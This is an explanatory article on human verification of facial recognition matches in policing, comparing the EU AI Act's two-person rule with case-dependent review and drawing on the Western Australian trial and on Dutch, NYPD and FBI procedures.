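# Human checks on automated identification: fixed numbers of verifiers or review matched to context

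## How automated identification works and where people check it

Automated identification uses a computer system to propose who a person is. The system compares a biometric sample, such as a face image or a fingerprint, with a database of samples from known people and reports the entries that resemble it. Police use it to find wanted people in a crowd and to identify people in crime-scene photographs. The proposed name can be wrong, and an innocent person may then be questioned or arrested, so many laws and police policies require a human to check the result first.

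The rules on that check take two forms. A headcount rule sets a minimum number of people who must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The European Union's AI Act sets that number at two for certain systems. Relevance-based oversight requires a competent and effective human check but sets no fixed number of people, and lets the form and depth of the check depend on the risk and the case. The term is a descriptive label, not a statutory one. Which form protects people better depends a good deal on the information available to the person doing the check (the reviewer).

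### From a face to a decision

On 8 July 2026, a 78-year-old man who had failed to appear in court walked past a police van with live facial recognition in central Perth. The camera flagged him and officers charged him with breaching bail, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The van was part of a five-month police trial.

The technical steps behind such an alert vary little between police forces. Devon and Cornwall Police (2026), in south-west England, describe them in an impact assessment. Staff compile a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and software turns each photograph into a template, a mathematical representation of the face. A camera films passers-by, and the software makes a template of each face in the footage and compares it with every template on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score,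 and the system issues an alert when a score reaches a threshold the police have set in advance.

The score is a point on one algorithm's scale, and scales differ between algorithms. The UK government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* records that British officials ran live recognition at the Welsh port of Holyhead that month with a threshold of 0.64, which is easy to misread as a 64% chance that two images show the same person. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* reported that British law did not tell police where to set the threshold; the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, had only advised forces to seek true alerts while keeping false ones to an acceptable level.

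In Perth, an operator watches the feed and an "engagement officer" near the van assesses the alert. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page, officers consider how alike the images look, the similarity score, and environmental and technical factors. One of them may then speak to the person to confirm who they are. Officers decide whether to arrest the person, offer help or let them walk on only after these checks. The force states that an alert is not in itself grounds for arrest, and writes in its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) that live recognition "does not constitute identification".

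In a retrospective search, an investigator starts with an image recorded earlier, perhaps a still from a shop camera, and usually has no name. The system returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches, and the reviewer picks one or rejects them all. If the software ranks the closest entries without applying a threshold, it will fill the list even when the right person is not in the database. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* quotes Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University, who points out that the software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests on clear photographs. She adds that nobody has independently tested it the way police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list.

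A third use, which the Metropolitan Police in London call operator-initiated, falls between the two. An officer photographs someone who is unconscious, or who may have given a false name, and runs a search on the spot. Parikiaki's *Live Facial Recognition deployment leads to arrest of wanted man* (2023) reprints the force's description.

The timing matters because a name is used differently in live and retrospective searches, as *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, explains. When a live search finds someone with an outstanding warrant, the grounds for arrest already exist, and the officer has to establish whether this is the right person, who is present and can answer. A retrospective search may supply the first reason to suspect anybody, and the person identified may not know about it until the police arrive.

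### Two errors and the size of the database

All of these are one-to-many searches. In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares their face with a single stored image, as at a staff entrance. The AI Act excludes verification from its definition of remote biometric identification because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 17* text, verification is likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights.

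Either kind of comparison can fail in two ways. In a false match, the system reports that two different people are the same person. In a missed match, the system or a reviewer fails to recognise that two images show the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, though good algorithms have made this trade-off much smaller. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, report that current systems can keep this rate below one in a million while missing fewer than 1% of true matches. Those figures are for images typical of government use, and performance is worse when images are poorly captured.

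A false match rate of one in a million is safe for verification. An impostor at a staff entrance gets one comparison, and so has a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted. A watchlist search carries a higher risk because it compares each person with everyone on the list. If *p* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of people in the database, a search for someone who is not in it yields *N* × *p* false matches on average. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* if the comparisons are independent. They are not quite independent, since relatives look alike.

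The Perth watchlist held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, checking each passer-by against all 4,000 would set off a false alert for about one innocent person in 250. Police scanned 1,380,882 faces during the trial, which at that rate would mean more than 5,500 false alerts. With the same false match rate, each search of a national database of ten million photographs would return ten wrong people on average.

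Police in Western Australia reported nine wrong alerts, so their system must have run at a far stricter setting. Nine errors in some 5.5 billion comparisons is roughly one in 600 million, though the watchlist may well have changed size during the trial. (The trade press has muddied this: Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* article gives 0.00065% as the "false match rate", but that figure counts errors per face scanned, and each face went through thousands of comparisons.)

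As a database grows, the most similar stranger in it is also likely to look more like the person being identified, and Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse for this reason. A strict threshold adds to the problem, because the few false matches that pass it are between strangers who look very much alike.

### What the reviewer sees

The Western Australian trial ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026, and the table shows cumulative totals from successive reports. The first-week figures come from Biometric Update, the three-month figures from Qazinform, which attributes them to the police, and the final figures from the police force. The last column and the first week's share of faces were calculated by dividing the reported figures.

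| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as share of faces | Wrong, as share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | over 130,000 | 33 | 2 | about 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The force presents the 0.00065% as a sign of high accuracy. That figure is the chance that someone walking past the van triggers a wrong alert. A reviewer needs the last column, because reviewers see only the alerts, never the 1.38 million faces that produced no alert. About one in 32 alerts was wrong.

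The share of alerts that are wrong can change without any change in the software, because it depends on how many wanted people walk by. At the Perth Royal Show, police scanned 223,749 faces and got 15 alerts, about one per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,700 across the whole trial. If wrong alerts occurred at the show at the trial's average rate per face, one or two of those 15 would have been wrong, or roughly a tenth. In London, the Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% over more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. British Transport Police had the same rate, with one false alert from over 330,000 faces scanned at London stations. But that was their only alert, so all of their alerts were wrong, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*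 (2026).

Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports that Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia wants errors measured against the number of people arrested. He argued that the true error rate will emerge only when the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. This measure conflates failure to convict with misidentification, since a court can acquit someone whom the police identified correctly. But he is right that a count per face scanned cannot show whether what the police did next was justified.

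The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that no one was arrested over the nine wrong alerts and that each led to a conversation with the person concerned. Taken at face value, this means that comparing the images caught none of the nine errors, and officers found them only by talking to the people involved. The force may have left out of its count any alerts that operators dismissed on screen, in which case the comparison deserves more credit.

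The figures do not cover missed matches. When the system raises no alert, it deletes the data at once, so reviewers have no record from which to correct a failure to identify a wanted person. They can only reject alerts, rightly or wrongly.

### Skill and caution

Of the 292 alerts, 283 were correct, so a reviewer who approved every one without looking would have been right 97% of the time. Percentage correct is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's performance, and researchers instead use two measures from signal detection theory.

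Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a reviewer tells same-person pairs from different-person pairs, apart from any leaning towards one answer. Response bias, written *c*, measures the leaning. Both start from two proportions: *H*, the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same", and *F*, the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer also calls "same". The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Then

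d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

Suppose three reviewers each judge 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs. Ann calls 84 of the same-person pairs and 16 of the different-person pairs "same". Ben is wary and says "same" to only 50 and 2, respectively, while Cara is easily persuaded and says it to 98 and 50. All three have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling faces apart. Their *c* values are 0 for Ann, about +1 for Ben and about −1 for Cara.

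If Ann, Ben and Cara each reviewed the 292 Western Australian alerts, their results would differ widely despite their equal skill. Ben would catch nearly all of the nine wrong alerts but reject about 141 correct ones. Ann would catch seven or eight and reject about 45 correct ones. Cara would reject only about six correct alerts but let four or five wrong ones through. Telling a reviewer like Cara to be more careful may only make her reject more alerts of both kinds, as Ben does. To catch more false matches without losing more true ones, a reviewer needs a higher d′. Even a d′ of 2 may be too high an estimate for someone reviewing alerts from a strict system, since Edakoth and colleagues measured 1.24 among untrained people on the hardest pairs they tested.

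### How many look, how well, and what else they know

Rules on human checks can govern how many people review a match, how well they review it, and what else they must know before anyone acts on it. People debating these rules often fail to separate the three.

Western Australia regulates how many people check an identification, how well they look, and what else they must know. Its assessment requires a trained operator and an engagement officer to confirm the identification before any action. This in effect requires two people, although the text specifies roles and gives no number. The training requirement addresses the second point, and the statement that an alert alone is no ground for arrest addresses the third.

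The British Home Office words its policy more loosely. The *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document* assigns "adjudication" of a live alert to one engagement officer, with support from the operator "as needed", and requires the officer to consider the subject, the system and the surroundings. This comes close to relevance-based oversight, because a second person joins in when the case calls for it.

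Reviewers who compare the same two photographs all rely on the resemblance that caused the alert, however many they are and however skilled. Corroboration is evidence of identity obtained independently of the system's match, such as a document the person is carrying. It can expose a lookalike when comparing the photographs cannot. A witness who picks the suspect from a set of photographs often does not provide corroboration. As the Eurasia Review piece observes, if the police put a face in the line-up because the software proposed it, the witness is choosing among faces that the search has already helped to select.

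## The European Union's two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. One of these duties covers remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition. Under Article 14(5), the organisation using the system (the "deployer", for instance a police force) may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it.

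The rule has not yet taken effect, and national law may exempt police and border authorities from it. It comes at the end of an article that otherwise matches the depth of the human check to the risk and the case, so the Act combines both approaches.

### Which identifications need two people

Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification systems, which appear in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The category includes live and retrospective searches but excludes one-to-one verification.

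The word "remote" keeps fingerprint searches at police stations outside the two-person rule. Slovenia, which chaired the member states' negotiations in the Council of the EU in late 2021, removed the word as confusing, according to Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions*. The governments restored it a year later, after they noticed that the law would otherwise cover fingerprints. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council clarifies certain concepts* reports that a Council working party discussed the change on 25 October 2022. When police take a suspect's fingerprints at a station and search a database for them, the suspect takes part, so the search is not remote. Article 14(5) therefore requires no second person, though a false match could lead to an arrest just as it could in a remote search.

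An operator-initiated search, in which an officer photographs someone on the spot, is harder to classify because the person may be actively involved, as when posing for the photograph, or not, as when unconscious.

The two-person duty applies when the deployer takes an "action or decision" based on the identification. An arrest is clearly an action, but the Act does not specify whether approaching a stranger to ask their name is one too. Police in Perth found the nine wrong alerts through such conversations. If the approach counts as an action, two people must confirm the match before the officer walks over, usually with only the images to go on. If the conversation counts as part of the verification, the officer who holds it can be the second verifier and can ask for a document.

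The two-person requirement applies only to confirming a match. A single reviewer can stop the deployer from acting on a match by rejecting it. The rule therefore guards against false matches but not missed ones.

### What the two people must do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording in force, which requires an identification to be "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". "Natural persons" means human beings, so a second algorithm cannot serve as one of the verifiers.

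According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the verifiers may come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it "could be sufficient" for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, but a recital cannot create or remove a duty by itself.

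A police force could meet the two-person rule with the operator who already watches the feed and one colleague. Perth's combination of an operator and an engagement officer would qualify. The British Home Office policy would not qualify in an EU country, because it lets one officer decide and involves the operator only "as needed".

"Separately" is harder to interpret. It could mean only that each person carries out and records a check, even if the second already knows what the first decided, or it could mean that neither knows the other's answer. Forensic laboratories use a procedure of the latter kind, called blind verification, in which the second reviewer does not know the first reviewer's conclusion. Neither the article nor the recital mentions blind verification, and the sentence about logs suggests the weaker meaning. Two names and times in a log can be proof that two people pressed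 a button, but not that the second person examined the images before hearing a colleague's opinion.

Article 12 of the Act requires the logs of these systems to record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The Act does not require deployers to record each reviewer's answer or the time each one spent, though doing so would make it possible to see whether the second reviewer ever disagrees. The legal text cannot guarantee that two people who check separately also judge independently, which would have to be tested by experiment.

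Both verifiers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Authority presumably includes the power to reject a match against a superior's wishes, since Article 14(4) requires that human overseers be able to override the system. Article 14 sets no measure of competence, such as a minimum sensitivity (d′) or number of training hours, and it does not require the deployer to test how many false matches its reviewers catch. Cara, the reviewer in the earlier example who accepts half of all different-person pairs, could satisfy the rule by holding a training certificate.

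The two-person rule is also partly a product requirement. Article 14 belongs to the part of the Act that regulates how companies design high-risk systems, and paragraph 5 relies on measures that the provider, usually the company that built the system, either builds in or identifies for the deployer to carry out. A provider might meet the rule with software that withholds a confirmed status until two people have logged in and approved the match. Denmark objected to this arrangement in 2021, in comments recorded in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). It argued that requirements such as human oversight really concern the user, and that the text should reflect this so that the provider would not be responsible for everything.

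### The exemption for police and borders

A second subparagraph considerably weakens the first by exempting systems used in policing, migration, asylum or border control from the two-person requirement if EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". The only justification Recital 73 gives is the "specificities" of those areas.

Only the law can declare the two-person rule disproportionate, so a police chief who is short of staff cannot. But the Act gives legislatures no criteria for deciding when it is. A parliament could write a narrow exemption, such as one for urgent searches for a kidnapped child, or it could exempt every police search in the country by asserting that two reviewers would be disproportionate in all of them. A non-binding summary on the European Commission's page describes both the exemption and the rule more narrowly than the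 article does. It describes the exemption as covering "specific" law enforcement or border control scenarios, while the article covers four whole fields of government. It also limits the two-person check to "critical decisions", a limit that does not appear in the article.

These four fields include the uses in which a false match is most likely to lead to detention. Outside them, the two-person rule has no exception, so the Act is strictest about the number of reviewers where the person identified has least to fear from the state. A stadium operator that searches its visitors' faces, for example, must use two reviewers, if data protection law allows the search at all.

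An exemption removes only the requirement that two people separately verify an identification. An exempt police force must still provide human oversight under the rest of Article 14, which does not specify a number of people.

### Duties that set no number

The first four paragraphs of Article 14 amount to relevance-based oversight. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The two-person rule in paragraph 5 applies "in addition". If two reviewers each glance at a screen for a second, the deployer may have met the required number but has not provided the effective oversight that the article also requires.

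Under paragraph 4, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely. A reviewer who reads a similarity score as a probability, for example, is misinterpreting the output.

The same paragraph requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. This is a modest demand, because someone can know about the tendency and still show it. During the negotiations, Portugal argued that awareness was not enough and that organisations should be able to demonstrate that their decisions did not rest on excessive confidence in the system. Its comments, collected in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021),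 also proposed a further category of oversight measures for users, consisting of training, record-keeping and review after the event. The final paragraph 3 has no such category.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This resembles the requirement for the two verifiers, but it applies to every high-risk system and does not specify how many people are needed. Support could matter a good deal in a control room, where a reviewer with a poor monitor and ten seconds per alert can make little use of training.

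Under Article 26(10), police need authorisation to use software for a targeted retrospective search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime. It must come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review, and police must obtain it in advance or request it within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The requirement therefore doesn't cover cases in which the software supplies the first reason to suspect someone, so those cases depend more on the human check.

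The paragraph also forbids police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output of a retrospective search. Article 5 contains the same prohibition for live searches. An officer might compare the two photographs, agree with the software and seek an arrest. On a lenient reading of "solely", the officer's judgement is a second basis for the decision. On a stricter reading, the officer has only looked again at the resemblance that produced the match, and the police need corroboration, such as evidence that the suspect was near the scene. The stricter reading would protect a lookalike better than Article 14(5) does, because both verifiers under that rule may work from the same pair of images.

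Police must document each retrospective search in the case file, and deployers must report each year on their use of such systems. Member states may pass stricter laws on retrospective searches, such as one that requires corroboration before any arrest, but they may also exempt their police from the two-person rule.

### How the wording changed

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, already included a two-person rule. The draft, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reprints alongside Italy's comments, required that at least two natural persons had "verified and confirmed" an identification. It did not require separate checks, specify the verifiers' qualifications, or include an exemption.

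Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), a side-by-side comparison of the drafts, dates the Council's position to December 2022 and the European Parliament's amendments to June 2023. The final text combines both institutions' additions.

| Text | People required | Separate checks | Competence, training and authority | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | at least two | no | no | no |
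| Council position, 2022 | at least two | yes | no | yes |
| Parliament's amendments, 2023 | at least two | no | yes | no |
| Final Act, 2024 | at least two | yes | yes | yes |

The required number of verifiers stayed at two. The Council made the check stricter with a one-word change but allowed governments to waive it. It also added the assurance in recital 73 that automatic logs could be sufficient. Parliament added a standard for the people doing the checking.

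The rest of Article 14 became more flexible over the same period. The Act requires oversight to be commensurate with risk and context, which the 2021 draft did not. The draft required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, and several governments thought this unrealistic. Spain commented that full understanding could be impossible and suggested "adequately" instead. Ireland doubted that it was feasible in large and new markets. Denmark pointed out that a provider would struggle to design for it, since understanding also depends on the individual overseer. The Act now says "properly understand".

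### What governments said about the number

The member states had until 26 October 2021 to comment on the draft. By then they had questioned the Commission at workshops. Statewatch's *Justice sector and high-risk systems* lists a report on one of these, an online workshop about law enforcement that Slovenia held on 30 September.

The Council's two tables contain comments from 19 governments, not including Germany. Only four commented on Article 14(5). The published version of the main table redacts some passages, but none in the row for this provision, which Italy, Denmark, Hungary and Ireland left empty. There was therefore no general opposition to requiring two people, though Spain and France wanted to reduce the number to one.

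Spain warned that biometric identification is frequent, especially in border management, and that double verification could greatly complicate the work and require an unreasonable number of trained staff. It added that police decisions are always subject to judicial control and can be appealed. Spain proposed requiring only one person, with sufficient qualifications in AI or its regulation and in the risks of remote biometric identification.

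The staffing argument is weaker for some border checks, because a gate that compares a traveller with the photograph in their own passport performs verification, which the final rule does not cover. The extra work arises when a system searches a watchlist, and the amount depends on the number of alerts. The whole Perth trial produced 292 alerts, so a second check of each would have added 292 decisions. A retrospective search with a long candidate list could take far more time. Under judicial control, a court can correct a wrongful arrest only after it has happened.

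France accepted human verification in principle but considered the two-person requirement burdensome and excessive, given the staff it would take and the difficulty of applying it. France also expected that police would need a formal procedure to record the double check, and it wanted member states to have some latitude in applying the principle.

Portugal, by contrast, feared that a human check might legitimise technology that authorities should not use in the first place, and it insisted that human supervision was no panacea. It argued that the rule would have a useful effect only if the two people assessed the match separately. It suggested that one of them might be in the field, seeing the person from a different perspective, instead of both sitting at the same screen. One of its two drafts asked for a "separate/independent assessment by each of them".

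In its comments on Article 14 as a whole, Portugal argued that oversight differs with the setting and the risk, and that deployers should provide sufficient, qualified oversight suited to the situation. This was consistent with its objection to the two-person draft, which was about what the second person would contribute.

Czechia took no position on the number of verifiers. At the workshops, someone had asked whether the "four eyes principle", as officials called it, violated judicial independence, presumably because a judge normally decides without a colleague's confirmation. The Commission had answered that the rule concerned the initial assessment of the system's output and did not apply to courts. Czechia wanted a recital to explain this, but recital 73 doesn't include the explanation.

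The final text contains part of what each of the three governments proposed for the paragraph. The word "separately" resembles Portugal's request, although "independent" was left out. The exemption gives France the latitude it wanted and covers the border checks that worried Spain, while the competence requirement partly matches Spain's proposal for a qualified reviewer. The sequence of events is consistent with these comments having influenced the text but does not prove it. Spain and France did not get the number of reviewers they wanted, but the exemption lets either country return to a single reviewer for its police by passing a law.

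### When the rule starts

The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it. The duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, now start on 2 December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law.

Systems already in use by then get more time. The high-risk duties apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the start date, with a separate rule for certain large EU databases. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that installs face recognition in 2027 and leaves the design alone may therefore use it for more than two years after the official start before the two-person rule applies. A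 private operator with an older, unaltered system has no such deadline.

The content of the rule has not changed. Regulation 2026/1744 does not amend Article 14 or Article 26, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks nothing in Article 14 as new. The regulation did soften Article 4, on the AI literacy of staff, which now requires organisations to take measures to support that literacy and states that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Both verifiers must still be competent, and this requirement now contrasts more with the general duty on literacy.

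The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, along with the Article 5 rule that police may not take an adverse legal decision based solely on the output of a live search. For now, EU law therefore requires something more than the system's output in these cases but does not specify how many people must provide it.

The Commission has a mandate to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and, since the amendment, expressly on Article 26 as a whole. These guidelines could settle whether "separately" excludes a reviewer who knows a colleague's answer, and whether a conversation in the street is an action or part of the check. The amending law sets a date of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap between the AI Act and product safety legislation, but no date for guidelines on human oversight. Providers have to design their systems before December 2027, and if guidance arrives late,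 their design choices may determine in practice what counts as a separate check.

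## The case for a fixed number of verifiers

People who compare photographs of faces make mistakes, and requiring at least two verifiers gives a second person the chance to catch them. In *Vakbijlage Gelaatsvergelijking* (Politie, 2024), the Dutch police's Centre for Biometrics explains that at least two experts search and compare the images independently because comparison is a human process with a chance of error. John Riemen, who managed the national biometric database, stressed the same safeguard when the Netherlands introduced face searches: "Possible matches are reviewed by two trained human experts, working independently" (Biometric Update, *Dutch police use Safran facial recognition technology to help identify suspects*).

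A police force can assign two experts even if no rule requires it. Supporters of a fixed number want a rule because the force might otherwise not do so when it is busy or when a detective is already sure of the answer.

### Enforcing a number

An auditor can test compliance with a two-person rule without knowing anything about faces. For each match that police acted on, the auditor checks the log to confirm that two different people verified the match before police acted. Software could do this for every case in a year. To judge whether a single review was adequate, the auditor would need the images, a competent examiner and a view on how much care the case deserved.

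Someone still has to carry out the audit. The FBI's FACE Services unit searches face databases for the bureau's agents. In March 2015, the FBI stated that it had audit procedures to prevent misuse. According to *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a study of face recognition in American policing, government auditors found the next year that the bureau had not audited its use of these databases in four and a half years. Del Greco (2019), in *Statement of Kimberly J. Del Greco*, told a congressional committee that a 2018 internal audit had found the unit's searches lawful and within policy. That audit examined whether staff were entitled to search, not whether they picked the right face. On accuracy, she reported that no agents had raised concerns when the unit asked them for feedback.

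Her description of the human check helps to explain why supporters want a fixed number. She testified that the unit's specialists conduct "multiple layers of manual review". That could mean two specialists, one specialist who looks twice, or a specialist followed by the agent who asked for the search. Her statement doesn't specify which, so an outside auditor would have no set number of reviewers to check for.

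A fixed number is also harder to waive under time pressure. Under a flexible rule, the officer who wants to make the arrest may decide how much checking the case needs, and urgency or a striking resemblance will tempt that officer to settle for less. A fixed number removes that decision, and although officers can still break the rule, they can't easily convince themselves they followed it.

American experience with open-ended duties gives this argument some support. A Washington Post investigation, summarised by Biometric Update, found that US police regularly made arrests based on face recognition alone, although the law required corroborating evidence. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, writes in a letter on the state's face recognition policy that police departments have long warned investigators not to rely solely on a match, but that without clarification these warnings do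 not prevent wrongful arrests. The group wants the policy to state that a line-up held after a search does not count as independent evidence.

The group asked for a precise definition of evidence, which doesn't mean it would favour a fixed number of reviewers. Police could ignore a required number too, but if they made an arrest with only one confirmation, the missing one would be visible in the log. If the rule only requires corroboration, an officer who interprets the term loosely can cite the line-up and claim to have complied.

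A headcount rule also helps the person arrested, who can point to a missing second name if they can see the record. Under a flexible rule, they have to argue that the review was not good enough for the case, and they will probably need an expert to support them. In New York, prosecutors must give defendants face recognition information under the disclosure rules, according to NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the city police's published policy. The policy describes a "possible match report" for the case file, which contains the photograph police searched with and a notice that a match alone does not justify arrest, but it does not list the reviewers' names among the contents. Even proving a breach may achieve little, because other laws determine whether a court excludes the evidence or awards damages.

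Finally, a second person limits the harm that one bad reviewer can do. If the first reviewer is careless, an attentive colleague may notice the error. If the first reviewer is a detective who already suspects the man in the photograph, the colleague must not know of that suspicion. A dishonest reviewer has to deceive or recruit the colleague, which is harder if the colleague is free to refuse. A rule that sets only the number of reviewers does not ensure that the second is attentive, unaware of the first's suspicions, or free to refuse.

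### Who the second person is

A rule requiring two people to sign is meant to produce two independent judgements, but it guarantees only the signatures. Whether the second judgement is independent depends on who the second person is and what they know when they start. Existing procedures differ widely on both points. The FBI entry below is based on Del Greco's testimony, and the fingerprint entry describes common practice, which varies between laboratories.

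| Procedure | Who checks the proposed match | What they know beforehand | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch police | two experts other than the one who searched | that someone proposed the match, but not each other's conclusion | the more cautious conclusion usually stands |
| New York police | other face recognition investigators, then a supervisor | which candidate the first investigator chose | the supervisor orders further investigation |
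| FBI face searches | trained specialists, number not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Fingerprint laboratories | a second qualified examiner | usually the first examiner's conclusion, unless the check is blind | they discuss it, and a third examiner or a supervisor may decide |

The Dutch procedure comes closest to two independent judgements. An expert first searches the police face database, CATCH, and works through the candidate list. The screen shows only faces and reference numbers, so that names, birthplaces and arrest records do not influence the choice. If the expert finds a possible match, two other experts compare the pair of photographs separately. Each grades the facial features on a form, for instance as corresponding, different or not visible, and gives a conclusion with reasons. The police store the forms, so an auditor can examine each expert's reasoning as well as count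 the signatures.

The force also tests applicants' aptitude for visual comparison, hires only those with enough of it, and has them work under supervision before they qualify as experts. If the first expert finds no match on the candidate list, a second expert repeats the search without using the first expert's results. This guards against missed matches, which the AI Act's two-person rule does not address.

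The two experts who compare the photographs are only partly blind. Neither sees the other's answer, but both can infer from being given the pair that somebody already thought the faces similar. A stricter procedure would also give them pairs that the searcher had rejected.

The Dutch government has publicly committed to this arrangement, so members of parliament have a specific promise to hold the police to. In Dekker-Abdulaziz, Mutluer and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2023), a record of written parliamentary questions and answers, the justice minister described the same steps and confirmed that they apply to searches of both criminal suspects' and foreign nationals' photographs.

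New York's procedure involves at least three people, counting the investigator who runs the search, but the policy specifies roles without setting a minimum number of people. It also does not require peer reviewers to work without knowing their colleague's conclusion, and they receive a candidate whom that colleague has already selected. An earlier NYPD patrol guide included a visual comparison, a background investigation and a supervisor's review in its definition of a possible match, but did not mention peer review.

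In Britain, a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match from the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. But the officer is working on the case and may want a result. Biometric Update's *Disclose facial recognition in discovery, no live biometric surveillance* reports that guidance from an association of American police chiefs would restrict facial recognition to specialists not directly involved in the investigation and would include a secondary examiner. However, the Major Cities Chiefs Association (2021) presents this guidance as best practice for local adaptation and notes that not every element is necessary, so a department can leave out the second examiner without breaking a rule.

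Campaigners who want stricter checks on face recognition can point to fingerprint examiners, who have a longer tradition of second checks. *Facial Recognition Technology*, by the US watchdog group POGO, argues that police should treat face recognition as a forensic tool that needs careful and precise use. Fingerprint laboratories commonly follow the ACE-V method, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. One examiner studies the mark from the crime scene, compares it with a known print and decides whether they came from the same finger. Another examiner then verifies the result by repeating the work. The second examiner often knows the first one's conclusion, and in 2004 FBI examiners verified a false match that linked an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the Madrid train bombings.

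None of these procedures establishes that two is the right number. In Police Magazine's *Should I immediately make an arrest when I get a match?*, a vendor recommends verification by three to five colleagues without explaining the figure. The best argument for two is that it is the smallest number that provides a second opinion.

### When reviewers disagree

A rule that requires two confirmations also needs a procedure for disagreement. Suppose one reviewer confirms a match and another rejects it. The police might then ask a third person, who confirms it. They now have the two confirmations they need, and if the log records only confirmations, nobody who reads it will learn of the rejection. Article 14(5) of the AI Act does not expressly rule this out.

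The Dutch police have largely closed this loophole. Each expert chooses one of five conclusions: many indications that the faces belong to different people, some indications that they belong to the same person, many such indications, no conclusion either way, or images too poor to judge. When two experts' conclusions are close, a fixed rule combines them. "Some" and "many" indications of the same person become "some", while "some indications of the same person" and "no conclusion" become "no conclusion".

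If the experts are further apart, a manager or senior specialist checks whether someone made a procedural error. If no one did, the manager records the more conservative conclusion. For example, if one expert sees many indications of a match and the other can reach no conclusion, the more conservative conclusion is presumably the second. If there was an error, two new experts start again, and if they also differ widely, the more conservative conclusion stands. Police cannot call in new experts just because they dislike the result.

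In effect, investigators receive a positive result only when both experts lean towards a match, and even then the police treat it as a lead that cannot serve as direct evidence. This protects people whom the system has wrongly identified, but it also rejects some true matches, because one expert's uncertainty is enough to prevent a positive result even when the other has correctly recognised the suspect.

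The New York policy is less clear. When opinions differ, the supervisor directs staff to "continue investigation for a possible match candidate", which could mean gathering more evidence about the disputed person or looking for someone else. If the supervisor does not approve a candidate, the detective receives a negative report. The supervisor's opinion therefore counts for more than the reviewers', and the policy does not state that a single objection is enough to stop a match. When fingerprint examiners settle differences by discussion, a junior examiner may give way to a senior one without having changed their mind.

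### Signatures, delays and scarce experts

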